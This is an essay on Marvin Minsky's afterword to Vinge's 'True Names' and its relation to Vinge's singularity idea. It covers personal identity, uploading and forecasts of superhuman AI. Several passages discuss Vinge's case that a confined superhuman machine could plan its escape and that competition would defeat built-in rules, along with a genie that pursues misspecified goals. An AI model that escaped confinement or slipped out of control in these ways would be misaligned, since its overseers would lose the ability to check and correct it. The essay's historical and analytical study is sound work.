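Other philosophers reject both compromises. *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* describes the view that we last as long as our bodies, or perhaps our brains, even if somebody erases our memories. On that view, Charteris dies in Providence. At the other extreme, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) imagines exchanging your parts with a duplicate's, bit by bit, until you have swapped places. He concludes that one person has both bodies all along. This would make Erythrina right, but he also claims that all conscious beings are the same person, so she would be Pollack as well.

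Minsky answered this question in the *Individual Identities* section of "The Society of Mind". If somebody replaced each of your brain cells with a chip that did the same job, the resulting machine would insist that it was you. He thought that whether it was right was "merely a matter of words", because sameness comes in degrees. You can't dismiss the machine's claim over microscopic differences, since you also differ from the person you were a moment ago. He still held this view two decades later, when he argued in a draft chapter called *The Self* (Minsky, 2005) that it seldom makes sense to ask what your identity is, and that you should instead ask which of your many models of yourself suits your present purpose.

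This answer is reasonable when one machine replaces one brain, but much less satisfying when the original is still alive. Charteris wants to know whether she will experience anything after her last stroke, and that doesn't seem to depend on what anybody calls the program. Minsky could reply, as Parfit would, that once we know everything about her body, her brain and the program, there is no further fact to discover. But he would need an argument for this, and the afterword doesn't contain one. He does notice that a hugely enlarged Erythrina might have little in common with the woman she grew from, another difficulty, which Vinge took up again in 1993.

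### Minsky's later hopes

By 1994 Minsky was recommending such a change for everyone. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* he argues that we will eventually replace our worn-out brains with artificial ones and choose how long to live. A transplanted brain would be no use to you, because you would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". An artificial brain could keep them, he thinks, and its builders would need to reproduce only as much of each part's function as affects the other parts. Minsky expects artificial minds to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute might seem as long as a year, whereas Erythrina expects to be slow at first.

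Minsky tried these ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and about outliving their friends. Minsky found this alarming. He reports that his scientist friends had enough problems to work on for centuries.

He also calls the intelligent machines of the future our "mind-children", a phrase he borrows from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Robots will inherit the earth, he writes, "but they will be our children". This is hard to reconcile with his promise of immortality, because people who replace their own brains might hope to survive, but parents do not survive by having children, however much of themselves they pass on.

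## How is the afterword connected with Vinge's idea of the singularity?

Vinge used the word "singularity" at a conference in August 1982 and in a magazine in January 1983, 22 months before Minsky's afterword came out. Minsky doesn't use the word in the afterword. Both men expected machines that improve themselves, but Minsky feared careless design. Vinge thought competition would produce superhuman machines no matter how careful people were, and that nobody could foresee what would follow.

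### The order of events

Vinge's best-known account of the singularity is an essay from 1993, so readers can easily date the idea too late. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates the magazine article to January 1993, ten years after it appeared.

Vinge described the first occasion several times. In 2003 he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that it was a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1982 conference (AAAI-82), which AAAI says took place on August 18–20 at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. In a March 2012 Wired interview, which *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012) reprints, he recalled "a conference with Marvin Minsky" and named the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan as panellists. His wording leaves it unclear whether Minsky sat on the panel or only attended the conference. Minsky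 had good reason to be there, since AAAI (1984) lists him as the association's president for 1981–82.

Vinge told Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Vinge met at the conference, agreed with everything except the new word. Moravec thought the change would seem smooth to anybody who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge came to accept much of this. He thought the world after the singularity would be unintelligible to people like us, but perhaps not to people who had grown more intelligent along the way.

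Vinge's magazine article ran in Omni, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* treats it as the earliest known use of the term for this idea in print. Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that any writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to follow the plot.

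The novella, which Vinge finished in 1980, already contains the idea of the singularity without the name. Months after the battle, Pollack still visits the Other Plane under government restrictions, but back in the physical world he can barely understand what he does there. He feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane feels. His few minutes at full power during the battle were as far beyond these visits as the visits are beyond his ordinary thinking. Thirty years later Vinge used a similar comparison, saying that Mark Twain, brought forward to our century, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. At the end of the novella, Pollack reflects that every race must pass through a few years or decades when its future depends on the goodwill of one or two people. Minsky was therefore responding to a story about the singularity,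 whether or not he heard the panel, but he chose to write mostly about symbols and the self.

### What Vinge means by the singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defines the singularity by its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Such an intelligence would speed up progress and could invent a still more intelligent successor. Vinge compares this with the rise of human beings. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die, and he expected machines to bring another speedup as large.

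The word "singularity" was in use before Vinge adopted it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, we would merely get more technical riches than we could absorb. He also thought Good had described the intelligence explosion correctly but had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that a superhumanly intelligent machine would not be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

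Vinge lists four ways it could happen:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large network wakes up, together with the people who use it.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

He later added a fifth, "Digital Gaia", in which all the small processors embedded in everyday objects wake up together. He found it the most alien of the five.

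"True Names" combines several of these. The Mailman is a program that grows aware inside a network, while Pollack and Erythrina become superhuman for a few minutes through their Portals. In his 1993 essay, Vinge even allows for a machine like the Mailman, with human-level intelligence on hardware weaker than a brain, if its builders accept that it will be very slow, though by then he called this far-fetched.

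Vinge thought that closely linking people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably an easier way forward than pure AI, because the human brain has already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he wasn't sure, because people have inherited a deadly attitude to competition from millions of years of evolution, and a mind built from nothing might be kinder. Minsky, by contrast, warns about the machines we build and shows no alarm at the prospect of an "unthinkably enhanced" Erythrina. The novella gives some support to Vinge's doubt, since Pollack goes to Providence with a gun in case his old ally has become the new monster.

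### The forecast

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. In the abstract of *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the earlier version of the essay, Vinge more boldly predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

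Vinge based the forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he knew it was uncertain how much computing power would be needed to match the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would reach that level in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than people believed, in which case the computers of the time could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. More than a dozen years later, he told Reason magazine that he stood by his dates. He still thought the singularity might not happen, and saw nuclear war as the most likely catastrophe to prevent it.

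Vinge's window for the singularity has four years left. AI systems do not yet match the beings he described to Blaschke, which would be smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative". They choose experiments well, but seem weaker at choosing which ideas to pursue. Both median dates for superintelligent AI in Jaffe and Sherburn's study fall inside the window, but the later one, mid-2030, leaves almost an even chance that such AI will arrive after the window closes. Vinge's prediction has already held up better than that of Good, who thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century.

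### Careless design or competition?

Minsky and Vinge disagree most about why people would build such a machine. Minsky blames greed and laziness, since we want the power and would like to be spared deciding what we want. A sensible person could resist both. Vinge thinks resistance would make no difference, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He believes progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

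This seems to conflict with his remark about rabbits. If a superhuman machine will be nobody's tool, winning the race to build it is no advantage, and a frightened government has good reason to stop. Vinge gives his best answer elsewhere in the essay, where he expects the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who take it, because they will think they are only adjusting a few parameters. Each earlier step brings an advantage, and nobody knows which step will be the last. His argument therefore depends on people not knowing how close they are to the decisive step, and it would be weaker if they could measure this and check on one another.

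Minsky and Vinge also differ on what a careful designer could achieve. Minsky's word "careless" suggests that enough care would prevent the disaster. Vinge considers two precautions and rejects both. One is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For each of the masters' days, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to plan an escape. Vinge calls a human mind running this fast "weak superhumanity". He expects strong superhumanity to differ in kind, because he doubts that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would add up to one human insight.

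The house is a less secure prison than it looks, because the masters built the machine to be useful, and it becomes more useful the more they tell it and the faster they act on its advice. If they sent in very little and read its replies cautiously, they might hold it for a long while, since extra time to think does not give it extra information.

The other precaution is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argues that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Minsky doesn't explain why the designers of such a powerful machine would be careless, and Vinge's argument suggests a likely reason, which is that care takes time and rivals could use that time to get ahead. Vinge did not conclude that effort was useless. He wrote that we start the process and that even a huge avalanche begins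 with something small, although it may be hard to know which way to push.

Minsky and Vinge also draw different lessons from our ignorance. For Minsky, people cope with the unknown by giving it the name of something familiar, and this usually works well enough. For Vinge, it fails with the singularity because we know nothing that resembles it, just as a goldfish knows nothing that resembles an interview. Yet when Vinge asks what the world would be like a month or two after the singularity, he does what Minsky says everybody does: he admits that he can offer only analogies, and compares the event to the rise of humankind.

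### The mind that outgrows its origin

Both men doubt that the self is a single, solid thing. Minsky thinks a mind is already a society of parts that barely understand one another, while Vinge expects technology to break the self up. Superhuman minds would exchange thoughts over connections far richer than speech, so pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggests that the richness of a connection might mark where one self ends and another begins.

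Minsky's theory gives a reason to doubt that a fast connection alone would merge two people. On his account, the parts of a brain can't translate one another's signals even though they are very well wired together. If that is right, two people would also need a shared way of representing things to merge.

Minsky imagines Erythrina and Pollack enlarged and in love inside the network, and asks, "What would those super-beings share with those whom they were based upon?" He then turns to the nature of ordinary selves and never returns to the question. Vinge asked almost the same thing in 1993 and explained why it can't be avoided. He argued that to live for ever, a mind has to grow, because otherwise it would repeat itself like a loop of tape after a few thousand years. He wondered "what fellow-feeling" the vastly larger mind could have, looking back, with the one it started as.

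He later used other images. In the 2012 interview he compares a person with the fertilised egg they grew from. You may understand the egg as well as it ever understood itself, but it would not understand you. In an interview with Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, he compares the self to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye turns the water in a bathtub blue and leaves a visible trace in a swimming pool, but in the end it is like a thimbleful in the Atlantic.

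The image of dye in the ocean goes back to the novella, where Erythrina recalls that Bertrand Russell, in old age, hoped to spread his interests so widely through the world that he would scarcely notice his own death. She offers this kind of dilution as a way to survive. In his essay writing, Vinge is less sure that it is one, and the image doesn't settle the question, because the dye is diluted but all of it is still there. Whether Erythrina has anything to fear depends on whether she cares about how much of her remains or about how large a share of the new being she is.

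### Evidence of influence

Vinge's essay draws on Minsky most clearly where it cites "The Society of Mind". Vinge writes that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be such a society, "with some very competent components". He is discussing fates that may be worse than extinction. Some of the components might be as intelligent as people and spend their existence processing signals for the larger mind. The parts of the mind that Minsky describes are too simple to care what they do. In the afterword he jokes about whether it is fair to cast spells on our "helpless hordes of mental under-thralls", but in Vinge's version the question is serious.

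Minsky says in the *Glossary and Bibliography* that the book's description of consciousness came from the afterword, so Vinge cited a book that drew partly on the essay. But Vinge was using the book's general idea, which Minsky had developed before he wrote the afterword. Vinge's references also list the 1981 Dell edition of "True Names", which has no afterword.

There is even less evidence that the singularity influenced Minsky. He could have taken the idea of self-improving machines from Good or from the novella he was discussing. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) includes him in a long list of people invited to comment on Vinge's idea, but this shows only that the organiser wanted his opinion.

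### How readers have used the afterword

Readers in 2001 mostly read the afterword in the Tor anthology. The blog post *StillTrueNames* expresses amazement at how little the other contributors added to Vinge's story and Minsky's essay.

Researchers who worry about AI have been more interested in the three risks. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes the passage on the "ultimate risk" in a long footnote, as an early discussion of how hard it is to specify what people value. The chapter appeared in a book called "Singularity Hypotheses", so the afterword did enter the literature on the singularity. Muehlhauser and Helm evidently quoted the MIT file, because the footnote puts delegation before self-deception and includes a sentence, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", that is missing from the Bluejay edition. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* also refers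 readers to a copy on an MIT server.

Muehlhauser and Helm also imagine a genie. It will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them everywhere for ever, with enormous power and no common sense. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, which conflict, it might rewire us all to want only to lie quietly on the ground. This extends Minsky's point about mixed wishes by showing what a powerful machine could do about the mixture. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest building machines around what people would want under ideal conditions, but Minsky would probably have asked which part of a person would decide what that person wants.

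Much of this attention comes from Luke Muehlhauser. His timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes the afterword in a list of works on the complexity of human values that begins with "With Folded Hands". In a blog post on Minsky's warnings, which Longterm Wiki copies, he dates the essay to 1983 and quotes Minsky as blaming "our greedy, lazy, masterminds", which sounds like a complaint about a few experts. The Bluejay edition has "we greedy, lazy, master-minds", so Minsky was blaming everybody.

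*Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, a University of Houston radio essay that Krešo Josić broadcast in June 2024 after Vinge's death, brought the afterword to a general audience. Josić explains the hidden machinery of the mind, the forecast that people would state their wishes and machines would write the programs, and Minsky's biggest fear, machines that improve themselves. He concludes that the two men's warnings "echo with striking accuracy". This is fair for the forecast about programming, but it is too early to say of the fear, since no machine has yet improved itself beyond our control.
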